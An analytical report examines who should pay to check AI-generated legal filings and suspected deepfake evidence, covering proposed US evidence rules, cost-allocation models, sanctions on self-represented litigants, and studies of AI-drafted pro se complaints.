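A careless filer has little reason to do any of this voluntarily, since making errors easier to find increases its chance of a penalty. A rule that lets judges ignore citations that lack a link or quoted passage would give it a reason. The rule would also give filers who rely on chatbots a reason to open the source, which many never do.

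### The cheapest checker for each error

The party who can check most cheaply doesn't have to be the one who pays. For example, an opponent's lawyer may be better able than a self-represented filer to judge what a case means, but a court can still charge the filer for that work.

| Error | Cheapest checker | Reason | How far the evidence supports it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case or wrong case name | Filer, or court staff if only a paid database has the case | A lookup is nearly free, and the filer can delete the citation | Strong on cost; good on accuracy, though genuine cases missing from free databases cause false alarms |
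| False quotation from a real case | Filer | A text search takes seconds with the decision open | Good on software accuracy; nobody has timed the parties |
| Wrong page reference | Filer | The filer can note the page while reading, but others must search the decision | Moderate; Verma shows that software misses many of these errors |
| Real case that does not support an important claim | Filer if it has read the case, otherwise the opponent's lawyer | The opponent will read the case anyway and wants to find a mismatch | Weak; it rests on reasoning about time and motive |
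| Real case that does not support a minor claim | Filer | Nobody else has much reason to read it | Weak, for the same reason |
| Fact known to the filer's side | Filer or its witness | Others need records or questioning | Clear in principle, but without cost data |
| Fact known to the opponent | Opponent | It recognizes the error immediately | Clear in principle; *Fletcher* is one good example |

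## Who must show that disputed evidence is real

A reader who doubts a citation can look it up, but no public register lists genuine recordings or photographs. If two sides disagree about whether a voicemail is real, one of them has to produce the phone, find a witness or hire an expert. In American courts, each side normally pays its own experts, so the party who must prove the point also pays for checking it.

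Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. A party with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough for a reasonable judge or jury to find in its favor, or it loses the point before the other side has to answer. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or jury is still undecided after hearing all the evidence. In most civil cases, that party must show that its version is more likely than not.

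### Where the burden costs least

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argued in 1997 that courts should place the burden of proof where it minimizes the expected cost of evidence. In their basic model, both sides know the truth and either can pay to prove it. The side with the burden spends money only when the truth favors it. Otherwise, the other side wins and neither spends anything.

Evidence law calls the party who offers an item the proponent. Suppose a disputed recording is genuine with probability g, the proponent can prove this for c_P, and the opponent can prove a forgery for c_O. The expected cost of evidence is:

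Burden on the proponent: g × c_P

Burden on the opponent: (1 − g) × c_O

For example, a landlord offers a voicemail in which a tenant seems to agree to move out. The landlord still has the phone, and a technician will copy the original file and its data for $300. The tenant would need an audio expert, who charges $6,000. In a second case, the costs are reversed. The landlord has only a copy that a former employee forwarded, while the tenant can get phone records showing that she made no call that day. In the table, 90% of such recordings are assumed to be genuine.

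| | Proponent's proof $300, opponent's $6,000 | Proponent's proof $6,000, opponent's $300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burden on the proponent | $270 | $5,400 |
| Burden on the opponent | $600 | $30 |

The landlord should have the burden in the first case and the tenant in the second. But the answer also depends on how common forgery is, which a simple search for the least-cost avoider would not account for. With the first pair of costs, the opponent should bear the burden once more than about 95% of recordings are genuine, because the opponent's proof is twenty times as expensive but rarely needed.

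The assumption that both sides know the truth is doubtful for recordings. A tenant knows whether she left a voicemail, but a company may not know what a former manager said on the phone. The company would have to pay for an examination just to find out whether it had anything to prove. Leaving the burden with the company could cost $6,000 for every recording instead of an average of $600.

### Rule 901's low threshold

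Federal Rule of Evidence 901 puts the initial burden on the proponent, the party offering the evidence, but that burden is light. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the proponent needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims. If the item is a voicemail, for example, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the facts is usually enough. The opponent can still dispute the voicemail in front of the jury but has to pay for any expert.

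This is sensible if nearly every exhibit is genuine, because requiring strict proof would then cost a lot and expose few forgeries. Deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that pass for real, weaken that justification. Daniel Capra (2024), the law professor who drafts proposals for Furman's committee, warned that a judge could admit a deepfake under the rule's "mild standards", the jury could fail to recognize it as fake, and the wrong side could win as a result.

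Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) introduces an article on this system's assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they cannot. Some people who work on the technology are pessimistic. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee's October 15, 2026 meeting she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not distinguish recent models' output from authentic material.

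### Forgeries and false claims of forgery

A crude fake costs little to expose. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches (Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*).

*Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* took more work, although its forgery predates today's AI tools. A former employee accused her supervisor of sexual harassment and produced an image of text messages she said he had sent to her old iPhone 5. The hospital hired a forensic expert, who pointed out that a heart-eyed emoji in the image had a design from later Apple software that an iPhone 5 could not run. After a hearing with witnesses, a federal judge in New York found that the plaintiff had fabricated the messages and dismissed her case in 2021.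 The judge also ordered the plaintiff, her lawyer and his firm to pay what the hospital had spent exposing the forgery. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the dismissal but sent back the order against the lawyer and the firm, because the judge had not properly found that they acted in bad faith.

A hospital can pay an expert and wait two years to be reimbursed. A tenant facing a $4,000 claim is unlikely to spend $6,000 on an expert if she can't recover the fee, and she may not have the money to pay it up front. A forger who keeps the claim small enough therefore runs little risk that an expert will expose the forgery.

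Even criminal investigators can miss a fabrication. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

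The opposite danger is that a party dismisses genuine evidence as fake. People who know about deepfakes find such a denial easier to believe, an advantage that commentators call the "liar's dividend". The family of Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla crashed on Autopilot in 2018, relied on a recorded interview in which Elon Musk praised the cars' ability to drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Musk had said it and argued that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. In April 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours.

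Tesla could have settled the matter by asking its own chief executive, while the family had to bring a motion and might have needed an expert. On Hay and Spier's reasoning, Tesla should have had to prove its suspicion.

In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a defense lawyer told a jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In 2021, a federal judge set aside the judgment for the defense, but both sides had already paid for a trial. Courts elsewhere have rejected such claims sooner. Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the judge accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected the unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

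Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception* reports that attempts to exploit the liar's dividend have failed in court. But a claim that would fail at trial may still make an honest party pay for an expert or accept a worse settlement. The outcome may also depend on who made the recording. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Axios in *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that false claims about body-camera footage could win acceptance where people distrust the police.

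Neither danger appears to be common in federal courts so far. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges, and 15 of the 931 who responded said a party had challenged a recording or image as a deepfake. But the survey could not count forgeries that nobody challenged, and it left out state courts. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who thinks fabricated images are especially common in family cases.

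### The draft rule on suspected deepfakes

Furman's committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) that divides the burden between the two sides. An opponent who claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate an item must first support that claim with enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it true. If the opponent does so, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

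At the second step, testimony from a witness who believes the recording is real will usually not be enough, since a good fake can fool the witness too. The opponent normally has to give notice before trial. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still dispute it in front of the jury.

Requiring opponents to show grounds for suspicion first makes it more likely that the recordings proponents must prove genuine are fake. Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, of which ten are fake, and that meeting the higher standard costs a proponent $3,000. If every proponent had to meet it, those with genuine recordings would spend $2.97 million. Now suppose an opponent must first spend $1,000 to show grounds for suspicion, and opponents do so for eight of the fakes and 12 of the genuine recordings. The opponents spend $20,000 and the 12 honest proponents spend $36,000. Two fakes go unchallenged,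 but exposing them by holding every recording to the higher standard would cost almost $1.5 million each. Among the challenged recordings, 40% are fake, compared with 1% of all recordings, which is a good reason to move the burden to the proponent at that point.

Much depends on what counts as grounds for suspicion. Brinsa lists the eight signs that Capra proposed in September 2026, including missing metadata (the data stored with a file about when and how a device made it), inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who has held it. By Brinsa's count, a person can see or hear at most two of them in the item itself.

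This could disadvantage honest people who keep poor records. A tenant's genuine video may have lost its metadata when she sent it through a messaging app, while her landlord's security system stores original files with a complete log. A skilled forger may also fake convincing metadata. Rebecca Delfino (2025), who proposed a different amendment to Rule 901, cites researchers who argue that neither eyewitness testimony nor metadata can reliably expose sophisticated deepfakes.

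Another of Capra's signs is independent evidence that contradicts the item. The draft leaves unclear whether an opponent's own sworn statement, such as "I never left that voicemail", would be enough. If it is, the tenant can start an inquiry without paying an expert, but a person who is lying can do the same. Requiring more than a sworn statement may mean that the people who most need an inquiry can't afford to start one. A judge could reduce both problems by requiring the proponent to hand over the original file after a specific sworn denial, before anyone hires an expert.

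The committee has not approved the draft or published it for comment. Baker Botts reports that the committee has studied the idea over six meetings and decided in May 2026 that no amendment was needed for now because courts had seen so few deepfakes. It wants a text ready in case that changes. Riana Pfefferkorn has argued since 2020 that courts already have sufficient tools (Starling Lab (2026)). The survey is consistent with her view, but also with many deepfakes passing unnoticed.

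### Louisiana's duty of diligence

In Louisiana, by contrast, Act 250 has required lawyers since August 2025 to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer violates the law by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing that fact, if the lawyer knew it or would have known after reasonable diligence. The penalties can include contempt of court and professional discipline.

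Because the duty arises before the opponent sees the evidence, it can spare the opponent any expense. For most exhibits, the lawyer may only need to ask the client where the exhibit came from and look at the original file. The standard also applies to careless lawyers, whereas the appeals court in *Rossbach* required bad faith before the lawyer had to pay under the judge's general power to sanction misconduct.

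The duty does not apply to people without lawyers, however, and the plaintiffs in *Mendones* represented themselves. The law also does not guarantee that an opponent who hires an expert will be repaid. A lawyer who made reasonable inquiries but was deceived by a client has met the duty, so the opponent would have to seek the money from the client.

### Machine-generated evidence and proposed Rule 707

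Sometimes the parties agree that a machine produced the evidence but dispute whether its result is right, as with a facial recognition match or a program's estimate of how similar two paintings are. If an expert relies on the program, Rule 702 requires the party offering the evidence to show that the expert's methods are reliable and that the expert applied them properly. But the party may instead call someone who ran the program and knows nothing about how it works. Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026)).

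Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8-1 to publish the proposal in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments.

The American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). But the proposed rule covers only evidence offered without an expert, which this objection doesn't address. The Washington Legal Foundation's (2026) objection to the wording is stronger, because "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. Most commenters also found the term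 too broad.

The foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. One such worry is that parties would see the rule as an invitation to leave out the expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Some other commenters saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

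The committee responded with a narrower draft that covers only AI and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. That exception could save a lot of money, because one independent study of a program can be used in hundreds of cases, while an expert charges for each.

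In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance even the revised draft until it had consulted technical experts that fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, partly because of the burdens on litigators.

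### Who pays for the information needed to check

An opponent who wants to test an AI system may need information that only its owner or developer has. At a hearing on Rule 707 in January 2026, one witness asked whether OpenAI would have to turn over its training materials or source code whenever a party relied on ChatGPT (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)). Providing such information could cost far more than the original evidence, and in American courts the party who requests information usually does not pay for it.

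In 1978 the US Supreme Court confirmed the presumption that a party who receives a discovery request pays to answer it. Robert Cooter and Daniel Rubinfeld argued in 1994 that a party deciding whether to make a request therefore compares its benefit with her own cost and ignores what the other side must spend. Suppose a request costs her $100 to write, costs the other side $20,000 to answer, and is likely to improve her result by $1,000. She sends it, although the two sides together spend $20,100 for her $1,000 gain. She can also gain from a request that is unlikely to turn up anything, because the other side may pay to settle rather than answer it.

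Under their remedy, the party answering a request pays up to a reasonable limit, and the party making the request pays the rest. If the limit is $2,000, the requester in the example would have to pay $18,100 and drops the request, but a request that costs $1,500 to answer is still free to her. The free portion protects people such as employees suing an employer that holds nearly all the records.

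Judges can already shift some of the expense. In 2003, a New York judge in the sex discrimination case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* ordered the plaintiff to pay a quarter of the estimated $166,000 cost of restoring and searching the bank's backup tapes. When a party demands records from someone outside the lawsuit, federal judges must also protect that outsider from significant expense, which would help a developer such as OpenAI.

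An unsupported claim that a recording is fake creates the same imbalance, because it costs almost nothing to make and may cost thousands of dollars to answer. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) works somewhat like Cooter and Rubinfeld's limit, because the party who wants an expensive inquiry has to bear part of the cost. It does not require the opponent to repay a proponent whose recording turns out to be genuine, though a judge could order repayment if the opponent had acted in bad faith.

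### Disclosure by a party who offers model output

Contract disputes may soon test these rules. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked people and AI models to predict them. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, practicing lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that when a contract omits a term, courts could treat a model's prediction of what the parties would have agreed to as ordinary evidence, open to challenge.

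To challenge a prediction, an opponent has to know how the other side obtained it. Arbel and Hoffman cite a critic, Jonathan Choi, who found that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the prompt's wording, the choice of model and the way a researcher processes the output. A party could exploit this by trying many prompts and showing the court only the best result. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of producing a favorable answer, a party that tried 20 would get at least one about 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman found that different models and prompts kept giving the same answer, so the real chance should usually be lower, but an opponent who sees only one answer cannot tell whether other prompts gave different ones.

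A useful disclosure would identify the model and version and include the exact prompts, the documents supplied and every answer, even the unfavorable ones. The party who ran the model can save all this at almost no cost, while the opponent cannot reconstruct it, so Hay and Spier's test puts the burden on the proponent. The committee's note to the revised Rule 707 supports the same conclusion, since it would have judges consider what records a system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent has received enough information about the process.

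With that record, an opponent could rerun the prompts for a few dollars instead of hiring an expert. Getting the same answer again would show that it is stable, but a model can repeat a wrong answer. In Arbel and Hoffman's tests, the models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. An opponent who can show that the deal was unusual therefore has a strong reply even to an honest and complete disclosure. Arbel and Hoffman also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties to a contract agree on a model before either knows which answer it will want.

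## Whether cost orders work on people who cannot pay

Rules that move the cost of checking from one party to another depend on the payer having money. A court can order a self-represented litigant to pay $20,000 for citing invented cases, but if she owns nothing that a creditor can take, her opponent still bears the cost. She may also have little financial reason to check her next brief.

### The judgment-proof problem

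A person is judgment-proof if he cannot pay in full what a court orders him to pay. Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects behavior in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has. Let x be the cost of the care he takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y his assets. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, but if he is risk-neutral and y is below L, he minimizes x + p(x)y and so takes too little care. He may also take up a risky activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

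In the earlier example of a brief, where others detected 30% of the errors that remained, the filer's $750 check was worth making only if she faced a penalty above about $5,263. If she has only $2,000, checking saves her an expected $285, whether the penalty is $6,000 or $60,000. Better detection could still make the check worthwhile. If others caught every error, it would save her an expected $950.

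Poverty does less to weaken the incentive for the cheapest check, which is looking up the citations to see whether the cases exist. If 20% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and the lookup costs $50, it is worth doing for anyone with more than about $833 to lose. Being unable to pay a cost order mainly weakens the incentive to do the slower work of reading the cases.

Shavell also showed that the problem is milder when injurers pay only if they were careless, because taking care then removes their liability instead of making it less likely. For the brief, this lowers the amount the filer must have at stake only slightly, from $5,263 to $5,000, because her check already catches 95% of errors.

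The effect on filing is larger. In the earlier loser-pays example, suing was worthwhile with a 2.9% chance of winning when the court could collect only $1,000 from the plaintiff. Once a litigant owes more than she can ever pay, another cost order takes no more money from her.

Shavell considered several remedies, each with a drawback:

- Compulsory insurance makes people pay for the harm they are likely to cause, but can make them less careful, as with insured filers.
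- A minimum-asset requirement shuts out people who could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returned to this objection.
- Making someone else liable, such as an employer, helps if that person has money and some control over the injurer. The case for charging AI developers rests partly on this idea.
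- Safety rules work without regard to wealth, but do not discourage people from engaging in the activity too often.
- Criminal penalties reach people without money, but are expensive to impose.

### More people suing without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, measured the growth of self-representation in American federal courts. They used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal 2005 onward, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For 54 of the 94 districts, they also matched cases to docket entries, the court's log of filings, orders and other events.

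| Measure | Before generative AI | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of all cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per represented case | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Plaintiffs account for the rise. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

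By the second quarter of 2025, each court was logging 158% more docket entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases than before generative AI. Most of that increase came from additional cases, since entries per case rose by only 38%. The entries include the opponent's responses and the judge's orders, so they measure total activity in a case rather than the litigant's filings alone.

The cases did not take longer to finish, and their outcomes changed little. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before generative AI and 63% afterward. Self-represented litigants won a clear victory in less than 1% in both periods.

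To look for AI-generated text directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints and has too few from self-represented litigants, because it comes from an archive whose documents come mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers.

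Shah and Levy describe their study as "necessarily descriptive" because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at the same time, leaving no group without AI for comparison. They say they have not identified a causal effect, yet their conclusion makes a causal claim by calling the increase "technology-driven".

### More citations and more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise across about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Both studies rely on the Federal Judicial Center's case records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate data.

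Cohen-Sasson's main addition is a comparison of 12,842 self-represented complaints from civil rights cases and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes, two categories with especially large increases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint for three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints had high scores even before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over that baseline, which was 13.9% of the complaints that did not use a standard court form.

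The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, again leaving out court forms.

| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Plaintiff appears for the first time in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
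| Court waived the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |

The differences in wins and fee waivers could easily be due to chance. The outcomes cover only finished cases, so quick dismissals may be overrepresented. The score also misses some AI-written complaints and flags some that people wrote themselves, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The extra dismissals may occur because federal courts require specific facts, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than facts the user has not supplied. Cheaper drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims, and chatbot output that supports the user's view can make a weak claim seem strong. Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate these explanations. A complaint that fails early costs the opponent less than one that reaches discovery, but the opponent may still have paid a lawyer to get it dismissed.

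### The dispute over causes and blame

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other causes, trusted an unreliable detector and blamed poor people for a strain on the courts. Some of these criticisms can be answered with the available data.

One proposed cause of the recent rise in self-represented cases is economic hardship. Georgetown Law points out that household debt has grown, and that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. But this would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell. Georgetown Law also says the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, around the financial crisis. The court administration's figures do not show that rise; according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the share in 89 districts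 stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. A recovery from the pandemic does not explain the recent rise either, because self-represented cases in 2025 were 62% above their 2019 level, while represented cases were 3% below theirs.

Georgetown Law also suggests that more people are suing for themselves because the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. This may explain part of the jump in fiscal 2025, but not the rise from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration took office.

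The criticism of the detector is partly right. Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark Shah and Levy cited did not include legal documents, and that AI detectors often flag the writing of people whose first language is not English as AI. One false alarm in 800 older complaints is good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. But few of those complaints came from people without lawyers, so the test is weak evidence about litigants who write their own complaints in a second language. Detectors also miss reworded text, which would make the 18% too low. Georgetown Law misdescribes the 1,600 complaints as coming only from self-represented litigants.

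KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI. The Stanford researchers who studied the counties had first adjusted their detectors for legal writing.

None of this proves that AI caused the additional lawsuits, since people who would have sued anyway may now use chatbots to write their complaints. Cohen-Sasson attributes 9.8% of complaints to AI when court forms are included. If that rate held for all self-represented plaintiffs, about 630 of their 6,423 filings per quarter would show signs of AI, but filings rose by 2,271 per quarter. The rest of the increase could come from AI use that leaves no trace in the text or from something else.

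The effect of cost rules depends on why the new litigants came to court. If many came because of hardship, fewer of them can pay a cost order. A rule that makes filing more expensive will have more effect if many came because drafting is cheap.

Data cannot settle whether it is fair to call self-represented litigants a burden. Georgetown Law is right that lawyers add to the courts' work too. Docket entries per represented case rose by 23%, and there are about five represented cases for every self-represented one. It also suggests that results for self-represented litigants may have improved, because the share who lost outright fell from 19% to 13% and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. But dismissals also rose, so the improvement is doubtful.

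### How many of them can pay

Waivers of the $405 federal filing fee give a rough idea of who can pay. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterward. Given the average number of filings per quarter, this means cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. Roughly three-quarters of the additional cases came from people without a waiver.

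Someone who can pay $405 may not be able to pay $10,000, and some people who qualify for a waiver never apply. But these figures suggest that many of the new litigants have something to lose. A modest order could influence them, while an order for the opponent's full costs may go mostly unpaid.

### The case against strict orders, and the defendants' reply

People who oppose strict cost orders point out that the same sum hurts some filers far more than others. A $3,000 sanction is a business expense for a law firm but can be a month's income for a worker. Self-represented litigants are also less able to avoid the error. As Liu and colleagues note, courts have recognized that these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases.

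*From Process to Evidence* found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI's legal writing. This gap is serious because a penalty makes people more careful only if they know how to be careful. A litigant who cannot tell whether a case supports her argument can avoid the penalty only by dropping the citation, finding help or giving up the lawsuit.

Many self-represented litigants have no better source of help than a chatbot. New York City has guaranteed free lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction since 2017, but The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* cites a legal aid lawyer who says that up to half of them still come to court without one. Chatbots seem to improve some documents. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" from self-represented litigants as well as invented cases, according to Bloomberg Law's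 *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

It is less clear whether self-represented litigants get better results. Levy told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it remains "very, very, very rare" for one to win. But settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Presumably some of those settlements compensate people for real wrongs, while others just save the defendant a legal bill.

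Defendants reply that they have to answer every motion, whatever the filer's income. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, a lawyer for employers, says these cases cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. Another defense lawyer, Minh Vu, received replies to her filings within an hour. These accounts come from lawyers who act for businesses and may remember their worst cases most clearly.

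Court orders give firmer figures, and they show that defendants recover only part of what they ask for. In California, a man sued over the rights to single-character website names such as "a.com". The law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for looking up fake citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation, and received just over $66,000. In Oklahoma, a school district asked for $7,000 after Oscar Brownfield, a former substitute teacher, cited fictitious cases, and the judge fined him $500. Mealey's' *Judge Ponders Sanctions After Plaintiffs Rely On 50 Cite, Quote Errors* (2026) reports that a Florida judge ordered two self-represented plaintiffs to pay $11,740 in fees and was considering adding more than $20,000.

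If a judge keeps an order small out of sympathy for the filer, the opponent bears the rest of the checking costs and so subsidizes the filer's access to court. That opponent may be a landlord with one apartment rather than an insurance company. Shavell mentions public funds that compensate the victims of drivers who cannot pay. A similar fund for checking costs would spread the expense among taxpayers, but opponents would have less reason to keep their bills down.

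Mohamed and Curran (2026), writing for a law firm that defends businesses, argue in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* that a cost order can deter even a plaintiff who will never pay it, but they give no evidence for this. The man in the website case appealed against the $66,000 award with a 456-page brief made up mostly of his old motions, at least two of which contained fake citations that the judge had already criticized. Their other argument, that an order can help a later court recognize a pattern, is sound.

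### How courts treat self-represented litigants

Most courts are lenient at first. Charlotin lists a 2024 Texas case in which the judge told the plaintiff to refile without the fake citations, and a July 2025 Florida case in which a litigant received a second warning but no fine. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases over the previous year in which judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine.

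Fines are becoming more common. Strom counted at least 24 self-represented Americans who had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, more than half of them since the previous December. That is still few compared with the 885 American cases involving self-represented litigants that Vaquill counted in October.

Judges take inexperience into account but do not treat it as a complete excuse. In an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes, the judge acknowledged that a litigant named Kimmel lacked a lawyer's experience and resources. The judge saw no need to decide whether Kimmel had used AI, because inventing the citations himself would have been worse.

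Courts restrict people who keep filing false or hopeless documents, often for other misconduct as well:

- An Ohio judge fined a disability claimant $1,500, restricted his future filings and dismissed his case, partly because he had repeatedly failed to appear (Mealey's' *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025)). The dismissal allowed him to sue again.
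- Canada's Federal Court barred a litigant from starting or continuing cases without permission, as Khan (2026), in *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions*, reports.
- A Florida appeals court refused to accept anything more from one litigant unless a Florida lawyer signs it, as Perez (2026), in *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*, describes.

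As an alternative to a fine, the Florida condition depends on wealth more than most fines do, because people can continue in that court only if they can afford a lawyer.

### Remedies other than money

A person with no savings may still have a claim worth protecting, so a court can influence her by putting the claim at risk. The table shows how much each filer expects to save by checking a brief, based on the earlier figures. The check costs $750, so it is worth making only if the filer expects to save more than that. A claim worth $15,000 could be a 30% chance of winning $50,000, and a claim worth $500 could be a 1% chance of winning the same amount.

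| Sanction for a detected error | Can pay $10,000, claim worth $15,000 | Can pay $2,000, claim worth $15,000 | Can pay $2,000, claim worth $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 order, 30% of errors detected | $1,425 | $285 | $285 |
| Loss of the claim, 30% detected | $2,138 | $2,138 | $71 |
| $10,000 order, every error detected | $4,750 | $950 | $950 |

The threat of losing the claim deters a poor plaintiff with a good case but hardly affects one with a hopeless case. It is also far too harsh a penalty for a single mistake. Only closer checking gives all three filers a reason to be careful.

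Striking out a document is milder than dismissing the claim, because the filer loses only that document. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order that struck a self-represented plaintiff's motion and replies because they lacked a required table of cases. The judge would normally have overlooked the omission, but the motion contained 13 false cases, quotations or statements, and the plaintiff had done this before.

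Striking out a filing works best before the opponent has replied. In *Williams v. Honl*, it came too late to save the opponent the work of replying. The filer can also use a chatbot to write a replacement in minutes. The evidence consists of individual cases, which do not show whether filers become more careful afterward.

Page limits, unlike fines, apply equally to rich and poor filers. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) describes an October ruling by Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal. Griffin wrote that judges are "a limited human resource" and complained of long, incomprehensible submissions, at least some of which she suspected came from AI. The ruling supports the need for limits but does not show that they work.

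Standard court forms, which leave less room for free writing, offer a hint that a tighter format discourages padding. Cohen-Sasson found that among complaints on these forms, AI-flagged ones cited less law than the others, 4.44 citations per 1,000 words against 5.79. Among complaints not on forms, the flagged ones cited more. This evidence is indirect, and people who choose a form may differ from those who don't.

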